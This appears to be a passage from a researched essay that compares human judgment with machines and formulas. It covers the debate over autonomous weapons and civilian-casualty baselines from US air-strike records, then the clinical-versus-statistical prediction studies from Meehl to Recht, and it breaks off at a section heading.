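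The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued earlier, notably in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), that machines might eventually behave more ethically than soldiers. Arkin relied partly on a 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary.

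These answers are useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers are naturally humane, but they don't show how often soldiers mistreat civilians. The first question measures an attitude, and a soldier can agree with a harsh statement without acting on it. The second measures conduct, but only what people will admit to, and it counts soldiers rather than encounters. If each soldier had met civilians 500 times, with the same small chance of mistreating them each time, a chance of about 1 in 4,700 per encounter would be enough for 10 percent of soldiers to have done so at least once. The survey also did not measure how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, which matters more for most of this debate because a robot may well make that mistake but will not kick a civilian out of anger.

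### Real soldiers, imagined machines

In a symposium that the *Harvard National Security Journal* published online in 2025, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic direct the charge of idealization back at Heller. They accept that soldiers are cognitively and morally flawed, but object that Heller compares them with "an ideal machine entity" that has none of the faults of actual software.

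To show that machines can tell real guns from toys, Heller cites a commercial product that recognizes certain weapons, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with "nearly 95%" certainty. Schwarz and Renic point out that the figure comes from a company's promotional video and that the product is meant to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Heller's other main figure, 94.78 percent accuracy, comes from a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods.

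Even if the 95 percent figure were honest, most of the people a machine flagged could be unarmed. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people, and it watches a street where 20 people in 1,000 are armed. It will flag 19 of the armed people and 49 of the 980 unarmed ones, so 72 percent of those it flags will be unarmed. Heller warns that soldiers neglect such base rates. A soldier might be less accurate on the same street, but a reader cannot tell from a test in a mall.

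Schwarz and Renic also doubt that developers can gather suitable training data for a battlefield, where people hide, camouflage themselves and may deliberately feed the machine false information. Newer systems recognize objects better than those in Heller's examples, but this doesn't answer the complaint about where the machines were tested.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a rejoinder in the same symposium, Heller concedes that companies have a financial interest in exaggeration, and that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must itself show that the machine performs at least as well as soldiers in that situation. He thinks this may happen soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in dense cities. He also argues that the objection about testing applies to soldiers too, because no army can expose its recruits to a realistic fear of death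 in training. That is true, and it weakens the case for assuming that soldiers are reliable, but it doesn't show that the machine is reliable.

### Soldiers who already work with machines

Both sides have so far assumed that a soldier and an autonomous weapons system (AWS) do the same job separately. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that this is already unrealistic, because many armies intend to combine people and AI. Programmers' assumptions influence what the software suggests, which in turn influences what the operator does. So when a strike goes wrong, it may be impossible to say whether the error was human or mechanical.

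The human part of such a team can be very small. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting on Project Maven, an American targeting program, in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bo cites a report by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to mark people as targets in Gaza. One source told the magazine that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. Faster approval can increase total harm even if the error rate stays the same. It also changes what a human baseline should measure, because a soldier who approves a list may have a very different error rate from one who searches for his own targets.

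In his rejoinder, Heller replies that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, and gives Ukraine as an example. He treats the question of mixed teams as empirical. He would welcome software that helps soldiers identify targets more accurately, and he argues that people's tendency to defer to a machine does harm only when the machine is wrong. When it is right, the danger is that people will ignore it, as the crew of the Vincennes did. He concludes that humans should be in the loop only if the weapon cannot be trusted.

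This rule is hard to apply to a weapon whose recommendations are usually right. The operator's value depends on how many errors he catches and how many correct recommendations he overrules, as with the specialist who checks the hospital's machine. An army would have to test the operator and weapon together, at the speed they would actually work.

### What records of air strikes can supply

Bo asks how anyone can compare machine and human targeting errors when statistics on the human errors are lacking. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but answers that laboratory studies indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. In one Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets in simulated combat. Marksmanship matters because a bullet that misses a fighter can hit a bystander, but marksmanship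 data don't show how often soldiers aim at the wrong person, which was Bo's question.

The closest thing to an observed baseline comes from American air strikes. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan, a *New York Times* reporter, obtained them by suing the Department of Defense. The assessments describe how particular mistakes happened. Before one strike in Ramadi, for instance, analysts saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review found that it was a person the size of a child.

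Estimates of how much of the harm came from misidentification, meaning that someone took civilians for combatants, vary enormously.

| Share due to misidentification | Share of what? | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Incidents in which the US military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians | Iraq and Syria | Hathaway and Khan |
| 17% | Incidents at casualty sites that the *New York Times* visited | Iraq and Syria | Hathaway and Khan |
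| 50% | Civilian casualties | Afghanistan | Larry Lewis, cited by Heller |
| 70% | Civilian deaths | Afghanistan and Iraq | Gregory McNeal, cited by Heller |

The figures vary partly because some count incidents and others count deaths. If a few misidentifications each kill many people, they will make up a small share of incidents but a large share of deaths. The figures also cover different places and years. But the gap between 4 and 17 percent probably also reflects how little the military investigated. *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), Consistent Life Network's summary of the newspaper's findings, reports that investigators visited the strike site in only one of 1,311 assessments and interviewed people who had been there in only two. Khan's article, on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes a 2016 strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in which American forces reported killing 85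 fighters but had in fact hit houses.

None of the four figures is an error rate, because all of them leave out the strikes that harmed no civilians. Estimating an error rate also requires knowing what share of strikes killed civilians, and the sources disagree about that too. In an interview with Democracy Now! (2017), Khan said that the American-led coalition had admitted to civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or 0.6 percent. KCUR's *'New York Times' Reporter On The Investigation Into U.S. Airstrikes In Iraq* (2017) reports that Khan and Anand Gopal investigated on the ground for 18 months and found that one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the acknowledged rate.

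Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If 0.6 percent of strikes harmed civilians and 4 percent of those involved misidentification, people misidentified civilians in about 1 strike in 4,000. If the true figures were 20 percent and 17 percent, the rate was about 1 in 30. An autonomous weapon that made this mistake in 1 strike in 100 would have about 40 times the human error rate on the first estimate and less than a third of it on the second. Neither estimate is sound, because the percentages come from different samples and reporters did not choose their sites at random from all strikes. But anyone who claims that machines would do better than current practice has to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

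The records also cover planned air strikes better than firefights, so they provide almost no evidence about Heller's recruit. They omit strikes that someone considered and rightly or wrongly rejected, which matter because a weapon that never fired would have a perfect record on civilian harm. And they reflect the performance of the whole existing process, including informants, drones, analysts and commanders. Khan said in ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017) that poor or outdated intelligence probably explained half of the incidents with civilian deaths that the investigation found. In one case, a fighter had left the area about half an hour before the strike. A machine better at recognizing rifles would have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same report.

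Poor records can also distort comparisons between weapons. E-International Relations describes a claim that drone strikes in countries including Yemen and Somalia killed over 59 times more civilians per strike than air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The claim relied on official figures for Iraq and Syria. If those figures undercounted civilian deaths by a factor of 31, the drone strikes would have killed only about twice as many civilians per strike. Agreeing on the data would not settle every dispute, either. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, reviews earlier work and finds that scholars have used the same casualty data to support opposing claims.

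The military could build a better baseline from its own files. *The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021) reports that officials admitted they had not analyzed their casualty assessments together to look for patterns. A useful study would sample strikes whether or not anyone had complained, include decisions not to strike, and send investigators to establish who was there. Researchers could then give a machine the same video and intelligence the original team had, and score both the machine and the team against what the investigators found.

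### Objections that no error rate can answer

Such a study could show whether a machine misidentifies fewer people than the present process does, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. Bo asks whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if it errs half the time, or only if it errs 70 percent of the time, and states have not agreed on an answer. Proportionality is even harder to score because it has no ground truth. Investigators can discover that a dead man was a farmer, but not whether destroying a tank was worth the loss of a power station, so a score could at best measure agreement with a panel of commanders or lawyers.

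Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if machines made fewer mistakes of every kind than people do. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Schwarz and Renic hold that killing has moral meaning only for humans, and that the decision must be made by someone who understands what it is to take a life and who takes responsibility for it.

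Heller replies that a human does decide, by determining what kinds of target the machine will attack. He adds that much of modern war already lacks the personal encounter that critics value, as when a bombardier at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. Schwarz and Renic deny that setting a machine's targets in advance is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack. A more realistic picture of soldiers can show how rarely they reflect at that moment, but not whether such reflection is morally required. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, object to machines that cannot act for the right reasons, but accept that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override the objection.

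The argument about legal responsibility depends partly on a baseline. Critics fear that nobody will answer for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Heller says that this counts against the weapon only if it leaves a larger accountability gap than exists now, and a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not guilty of a war crime either. The US record supports his point about current practice. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined sixteen service members but found that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan know of no case in which US service members were held criminally responsible for such mistakes in the counterterrorism campaign.

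Critics who contrast unaccountable machines with accountable soldiers are therefore idealizing soldiers again. Bo accepts that the gap exists but refuses to treat it as the standard, because states could narrow it. She expects the law to focus more on people who knowingly take risks or fail to supervise a weapon, and asks when programmers should be liable too. Hathaway and Khan put more weight on states' duty to correct systems that keep producing the same mistakes, which would be useful whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

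## What did fair contests between clinicians and formulas show?

Psychologists have scored people and formulas on the same cases for about a century, though nobody has done this for soldiers and autonomous weapons. In these contests, a professional and a formula each predict something about the same people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will get good grades, and the researcher then checks the predictions against what happened. The formulas have usually won or tied.

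### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl studied psychology at Minnesota, where he was torn between the Freudian ideas that had drawn him to the subject and teachers who insisted on statistics. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) grew out of lectures on that conflict. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates the book's central question, which is whether a person or a statistical rule predicts better, given a fixed set of facts about a case and a short list of possible outcomes. The person weighs the facts mentally, while the rule relies on how often each outcome followed such facts in the past. Psychologists call the person's approach clinical judgment, even when the person is a parole officer or a banker, and call the use of a rule the actuarial method.

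Fair contests between clinicians and formulas compare ways of combining facts, not choices about which facts to collect. A formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn, coded as a number, and a doctor can use a test score in forming a hunch.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Meehl's two main conditions for a fair contest. One is that both sides use exactly the same data. If the expert has met the patient but the formula uses only the file, a win for the expert could come from better reasoning or from extra information. If the formula wins with less data, extra information can't explain the result.

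The other condition is that luck must not inflate the formula's score. When a researcher chooses the weights in a formula to fit a set of cases, the weights also fit chance patterns in those cases. With *k* factors and *n* cases, a fitted formula will on average seem to explain a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in outcomes even if every factor is useless. With 21 factors, that share is 21 percent for 100 cases but only 0.7 percent for 3,000. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the formula on cases that weren't used to fit it. Researchers can also use a very large sample, or give every factor the same weight so that there are no weights to fit.

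### Parolees, patients and biopsies

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known contest in 1928. He studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, 1,000 from each of three prisons. For each man he checked 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave him a point for each one that experts considered favourable. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

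Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, and Recht gives figures for two of them. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30 percent of the time and the second 51 percent. Burgess's points, with a cut-off of ten, were right 86 percent of the time about success and 51 percent about violation, so the first psychiatrist did clearly worse on violations and the second on successes. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count three psychiatrists and describe them as slightly better than the points at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure.

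The psychiatrists also had an advantage that Meehl's two conditions do not cover, because they could call a man uncertain while the points gave a prediction for everybody. Suppose a psychiatrist and a formula would each be right in 90 percent of 600 easy cases and 60 percent of 400 hard ones. If the psychiatrist answers only the easy cases and the formula answers all 1,000, the psychiatrist will score 90 percent and the formula 78. A fair contest therefore has to score both on the same cases as well as give them the same data.

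Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study came closer to Meehl's ideal. Twenty-nine judges, some experts and some novices, classified 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic from their results on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. A simple rule added three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cut-off. It was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the average judge and 67 percent for the best.

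With 861 cases, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the rule's lead over the average judge was real. Its lead over the best judge is less certain. The rule was the best of a great many that Goldberg tried, so luck may have raised its score a little. Luck may also have raised the best judge's score. If all 29 judges had been 62 percent accurate and had made independent errors, the highest score would still have been about 65 percent.

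Some of the well-known contests were small. In 1979, Dano Leli and Susan Filskov found that a formula based on two measures of intellectual decline classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. In their follow-up, *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (1984), they gave experienced clinicians and trainees the intelligence-test records of 24 people, half of whom had brain impairments. Dawes and colleagues list the study among those in which the formula did better. On 24 cases, however, a score of 83 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

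Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study is more revealing because the formula used the experts' own observations. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. They rated each slide for nine features they considered relevant and for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but better than chance when Einhorn tested it on further cases. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

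### How people lose information

Psychologists explain this loss with the "lens model", which *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) applies to hiring. The model divides a person's accuracy into parts. *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible formula based on the available facts. *G* measures how closely the person's usual way of weighting the facts agrees with that formula. *R*ₛ measures how consistently the person sticks to those weights from case to case. If the person has no further insight, the correlation between prediction and outcome is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

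If *G* were 0.9, *R*ₑ 0.5 and *R*ₛ 0.7, the person's predictions would correlate 0.32 with the outcome. A formula that applied the person's usual weights the same way every time would reach 0.45. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) set out the conditions under which a model of a judge will beat the judge it copies, and Kuncel and colleagues report that such models consistently do.

Most of a person's departures from their usual weights seem to be noise. An interviewer might, for example, give more weight to exam results for one candidate than for the next without any good reason. Departures could also reflect insight, and the full lens model has a term for the accuracy this would add, but Kuncel and colleagues report that the term is typically zero or very small.

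### Counting wins and ties

Single studies can mislead, so later researchers gathered them together. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They left out studies in which the two sides had predicted different cases, or the formula had information that the people lacked. Their measure of a clear win was equivalent to being right 60 percent of the time against 50. (Recht puts the threshold at about five points, but Grove and Meehl's own example is ten.)

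By that measure, the formula did better in 64 studies (47 percent), people did better in 8 (6 percent), and 64 (47 percent) were ties. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula's share ranges from 33 to 47 percent and people's from 6 to 16 percent. The eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and to the extra information that people often had.

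Grove and Meehl would award the ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. This review supports the claim that formulas outperform clinicians on average, but they didn't do so in half of the studies.

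*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. Across the 48 comparisons in the strictest set, the statistical method was 13 percent more accurate on average. By Recht's breakdown, the formula won 52 percent, the clinicians won 10 percent, and 38 percent were ties. The two reviews cover much of the same period and literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

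Kuncel and colleagues later collected 25 samples of workers and students. In each, experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome, and the formula had no information that the experts lacked.

| What they predicted | Formula's average correlation with the outcome | Experts' average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
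| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Some of these formulas were tested on the same people used to fit their weights, and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for that in two ways. The stricter correction estimates how a formula would do on its next batch of applicants. Under that correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, so Meehl's condition about new cases still makes a difference sixty years later.

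Until recently, the evidence on crime was weaker than its reputation suggested. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews that had found structured risk assessments better than unstructured judgment. None of those reviews had compared the two directly, and 89 percent of the studies behind them had serious flaws. Many of the studies had used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' predictions. Those decisions are a poor human baseline because a judge may release someone for many reasons besides low risk.

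To fill the gap, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, published their plan in advance and then analysed 31 studies that made direct comparisons, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided people did, and the result held after the researchers accounted for the studies' flaws. The original conclusion was therefore right, although the earlier evidence had been too weak to establish it.

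### Where doctors hold their own

Medical diagnosis is the main exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections. Every rule had been tested on a different population from the one used to develop it. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, though in 9 of those 36 the rule also ruled out the condition in more people. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, and in both of those 2 it raised more false alarms.

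A study of 8,138 patients with a suspected clot in the lung shows why overall accuracy can be a misleading way to compare doctors with a rule. The doctors detected 71 percent of the 561 clots and correctly cleared 69 percent of the patients who had none. A rule designed to be cautious detected 96 percent of the clots but cleared only 25 percent of the other patients. The rule therefore missed about 22 clots where the doctors missed about 163, but it would have sent about 5,700 patients without a clot for further tests, compared with the doctors' 2,300 or so. Overall, the doctors were right about 69 percent of patients and the rule about 30 percent, but a patient who fears dying of a missed clot might still prefer the rule. Sanders and colleagues suspect that most differences between doctors and rules come from where the threshold for a positive result is set, rather than from skill.

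These studies did not meet Meehl's condition of equal data, because the doctors had usually examined the patients. Dawes and colleagues make the same point about two earlier medical studies in which doctors won. In one, a scoring system for intensive care lost to the judgment of a specialist who had taken the patient's history and examined the patient. A later version of the system beat such judgments.

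The medical results therefore do not refute Meehl, who asked whether clinicians or formulas combine a given set of facts better. A hospital deciding whether to replace a doctor's assessment with a rule faces a different question, because its doctors will go on examining patients. A baseline that excludes what they learn from doing so would be too low, so the review by Sanders and colleagues is the better guide for that decision.

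### Did the studies handicap the experts?

In most of the 136 studies, the people had more information than the formula, although defenders of clinical judgment have complained that researchers denied the experts their best source, the interview. In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study, an early example, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their test scores, school records, personality results and an eight-page form about home life, and then interviewing them. The formula used only an aptitude score and high school record. For the 89 women, the two did about equally well, with correlations of 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors. For the 73 men, the formula did better, with 0.45 to the counsellors' 0.35.

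Interviews may even make clinicians' predictions worse. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the information included a clinical interview. The counsellors' experience suggests this may happen because a vivid conversation can distract from two numbers that predict better. But this finding is about interviews and human behaviour, and a doctor who presses on a painful abdomen may still learn something that isn't in the patient's file.

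A second complaint is that the tasks were artificial. That is a fair criticism of Goldberg's study, since a clinician would not normally diagnose a stranger from a questionnaire alone. It doesn't apply to the Pennsylvania parole interviewers whom John Carroll and colleagues studied in the late 1970s, who were doing their ordinary work. The parole board departed from their recommendation only once in 743 final decisions. The interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. Over the next year, about a quarter of the men on parole failed in some way, and no rating correlated above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using three facts, all available to the interviewers, reached a correlation of 0.22. Both figures cover only the prisoners the board released, a limitation known as selective labels.

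Phyllis Wittman's 1941 contest also took place in a working hospital. Psychiatric staff met to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and a 30-item scale was used to make predictions for the same patients. Based on the published percentages, the scale was right for about 81 percent of all 343 patients and the staff for about 45 percent. Many of the items were the psychiatrists' own impressions, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. A staff meeting also judged whether the treatment had worked, so the staff's expectations may well have made their predictions look better than they were.

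Researchers narrowed the task by asking clinicians to choose from a short list. Meehl himself thought people were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what might be troubling a patient in the first place. So a clinician who loses to a formula in these contests may still be good at most of the job.

Finally, critics have said that the judges were inexperienced. Some were, and Sanders and colleagues found that half of the studies they reviewed didn't report the doctors' experience. But when researchers could compare beginners with veterans, experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did against formulas. Grove and Meehl are impatient with clinicians who accept all this but claim to be exceptions. If one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician needs a record of results to show that he or she is one of them.

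### When people can overrule the formula

Grove and Meehl object that letting an expert decide after seeing the formula's answer, though a natural compromise, doesn't avoid the choice between expert and formula. When the formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and an admissions committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant.

Experiments on the compromise have had discouraging results. Goldberg gave experts his rule for telling neurosis from psychosis, and their judgments were still less accurate than the rule. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen (1986) asked people to pick the winners of baseball's National League Most Valuable Player award from 1940 to 1961, and told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 right answers.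 People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew less both averaged fewer than 14. The less knowledgeable group did better, apparently because they used the rule more often, even though the experts were more likely to remember who had actually won.

Even an expert with real insight can lower a formula's accuracy by overruling it. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and an expert overrules it in 20. If the expert chose those 20 at random, the formula would be wrong in about 6 of them. Suppose a better expert picks 20 cases in which it is wrong 9 times, 50% more than by chance. This expert corrects 9 errors but spoils 11 right answers, so the score falls to 68. Overruling improves the score only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrules. That can happen when the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks,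 as in Meehl's example of a man who won't be going to the cinema because he has a broken leg.

Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested this arrangement in only a few contexts. There are also ways to use people's knowledge without letting them overrule a formula. In a business study, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) recommended always giving equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's. The managers had inside information, and equal weighting made use of it without letting them decide in each case how much it should count.

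Dawes tried a related experiment on his own colleagues at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly included some from below it who had other strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of them was rated high enough to have a chance of admission. The test showed that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not whether either was right about the people they turned away, since nobody saw how those people would have done.

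### Why experts overrated themselves

Professionals kept trusting their judgment despite decades of such results, and most were probably sincere. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, reviews research on clinicians who believe they succeed by weighing many facts in complex combinations. These beliefs are "largely illusory" because people have trouble detecting patterns among even two or three variables, and simple formulas can usually reproduce their judgments.

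Ordinary work does little to correct the illusion. A parole interviewer may never hear what became of most of the people he or she assessed. The interviewer is more likely to hear about a parolee who went back to jail than one who found a job, and can't find out how a prisoner who was never released would have done on parole. Even complete feedback can make interviewers seem more skilled than they are. In Pennsylvania, about three-quarters of the parolees got through the year, so an interviewer who expected all of them to succeed would have been right about 75 percent of the time without any skill at telling them apart.

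Hindsight makes matters worse, because after a man is rearrested, the interviewer can reread his file and find warning signs that now seem obvious. The files of men who weren't rearrested may contain the same signs, but nobody has a reason to reread them. People also remember the times a hunch beat the test score more readily than the times it didn't, and they tell trainees about the successes. Grove and Meehl call clinical experience "a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when nobody has counted how often the predictions were right.

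This makes reputation a poor human baseline. Two of Burgess's psychiatrists held the same kind of post, but about 30 percent of the violations one predicted were correct, compared with about 51 percent for the other. Experts' self-assessments are no better, because the lack of feedback that impairs their judgment also impairs their sense of how good it is.

### Weak formulas and new settings

Many of the winning formulas still predicted poorly. The Pennsylvania formula's correlation of 0.22 means it explained about 5 percent of the variation in how parolees fared. Much of the rest may be impossible to predict, because it depends on events such as which old friends a man meets in his first few days out of prison. The formula did better than the interviewers, but a board that relied on it would be wrong about a great many people. Outperforming a weak baseline is little evidence that a method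 is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in prison.

*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) warns that simply calling modern risk tools better than clinicians is too optimistic. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) found that the tools' performance was uneven and that 49 of 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

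A formula can also lose accuracy in a new setting. Half of the people in Leli and Filskov's study, for instance, had brain impairments, and few clinics see such a mixture. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20-point lead could lose 10 points and still be ahead. They add that formulas with equal or even scrambled weights often do remarkably well, so the exact weights matter less than people suppose. Their reply works for large leads, but nearly half of their own 136 studies showed no clear lead, and a formula that starts level and loses 10 points will do worse than the people it replaces.

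To find out, a clinic can follow Grove and Meehl's suggestion and have a trainee or clerk record the formula's predictions, the staff's predictions and the outcomes for a few hundred cases. With 300 cases, a success rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point loss. The records would also give the clinic an observed baseline for its own staff, which few of the professionals in this dispute ever had.

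## Does scoring by averages favour the formula from the start?

Formulas matched or beat clinicians in most studies that compared them. Recht, a computer scientist, accepts this record but thinks the design of the comparisons almost guaranteed it. He argues that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition" when the possible outcomes are few, the data are fixed and success is averaged over many cases. If he is right, the studies may be weaker evidence about how well clinicians think than they seem.

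### The best rule for identical records

Suppose that *N* people each have a record *x*, which holds everything the contest allows a forecaster to know about them. The forecaster makes a prediction *pᵢ* for person *i*, and the outcome *yᵢ* later turns out to be 1 (the person breaks parole, say) or 0. A scoring function *S* sets the penalty for each prediction, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The forecaster's average score, where lower is better, is

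average score = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*pᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

with the sum taken over all *N* people. Two people with the same record look identical to the forecaster, so Recht requires the same prediction for both. He then sorts everyone into groups with identical records. If a group has *nₓ* members and a share *qₓ* of them have outcome 1, the same average becomes

average score = Σ (*nₓ*/*N*) × [*qₓ* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *qₓ*) *S*(*p*, 0)]

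with the sum now taken over groups. A prediction for one group has no effect on the others, so the best strategy is to pick, for each group, the *p* that makes its bracket as small as possible. The bracket contains only the penalties, which the organizers fixed in advance, and *qₓ*, which is a matter of counting. The best prediction for a person therefore depends only on how often people with the same record had each outcome.

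When the score counts right and wrong answers, the best strategy is to always predict the group's more common outcome. If 70 of 100 identical cases turn out positive, someone who always predicts "positive" is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who predicts "positive" for a random 70 percent of the cases will, on average, get 49 of the positive cases and 9 of the negative ones right, for a score of 58 percent. If forecasters give probabilities and the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome (the Brier score), the best answer is "70 percent" every time. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

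However, the derivation describes the best rule in hindsight, once the outcomes are known. A real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases. Burgess had 21 facts about each of only 3,000 parolees. If each fact was a yes or a no, there were 2,097,152 possible records, so he added up points instead of counting outcomes for each record. A shortcut like that can be much less accurate than the best rule, and the derivation doesn't rule out a sensible person doing better than the shortcut.

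People sometimes did at least as well as the formula, so it was not bound to win. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of excerpts from Meehl's book, includes a 1936 comparison on 100 Harvard freshmen. Three members of the dean's office and a formula predicted the students' grades, and the formula came second of the four. The three people also had letters of recommendation, and 100 students were too few to tell whether the best of the three really predicted better than the formula.

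The derivation also can't explain how badly people sometimes lose. In another study in Meehl's book, skilled readers rated features of cases from notes of a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. The readers' own predictions were worthless, and they did not agree with one another. Recht's argument shows why the readers could not have beaten an ideal rule based on the same ratings, but it doesn't explain why they lost to a crude one.

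The past rates must also still hold. Suppose that only 40 of the next 100 people with the same record turn out positive. The rule that always predicts "positive" now scores 40, while the random guesser scores 46. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's experience also comes from the past and goes out of date. Their reply is fair, but it means that both the formula and the clinician need regular checks.

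### Do averages apply to one person?

Some psychologists objected to using averages at all. In 1942 Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of doing so. He is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine: if each patient's uniqueness makes averages useless, it makes a doctor's experience with earlier patients useless too.

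Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two six-shot revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. Anyone who wants to live will take the revolver with one round, even though there is no series of games to average over. Frequencies are therefore a sensible guide even to a single decision.

Choosing which frequency to use is harder. To estimate Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, an actuary could start with the fact that he was a white man of 75. The actuary would raise the estimate after learning of his damaged heart valve, and lower it after learning that he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each figure would be correct for the group it described. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups, and narrower groups contain fewer people to count. Somebody has to decide which facts to include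 in the record before Recht's derivation can begin.

### The broken leg

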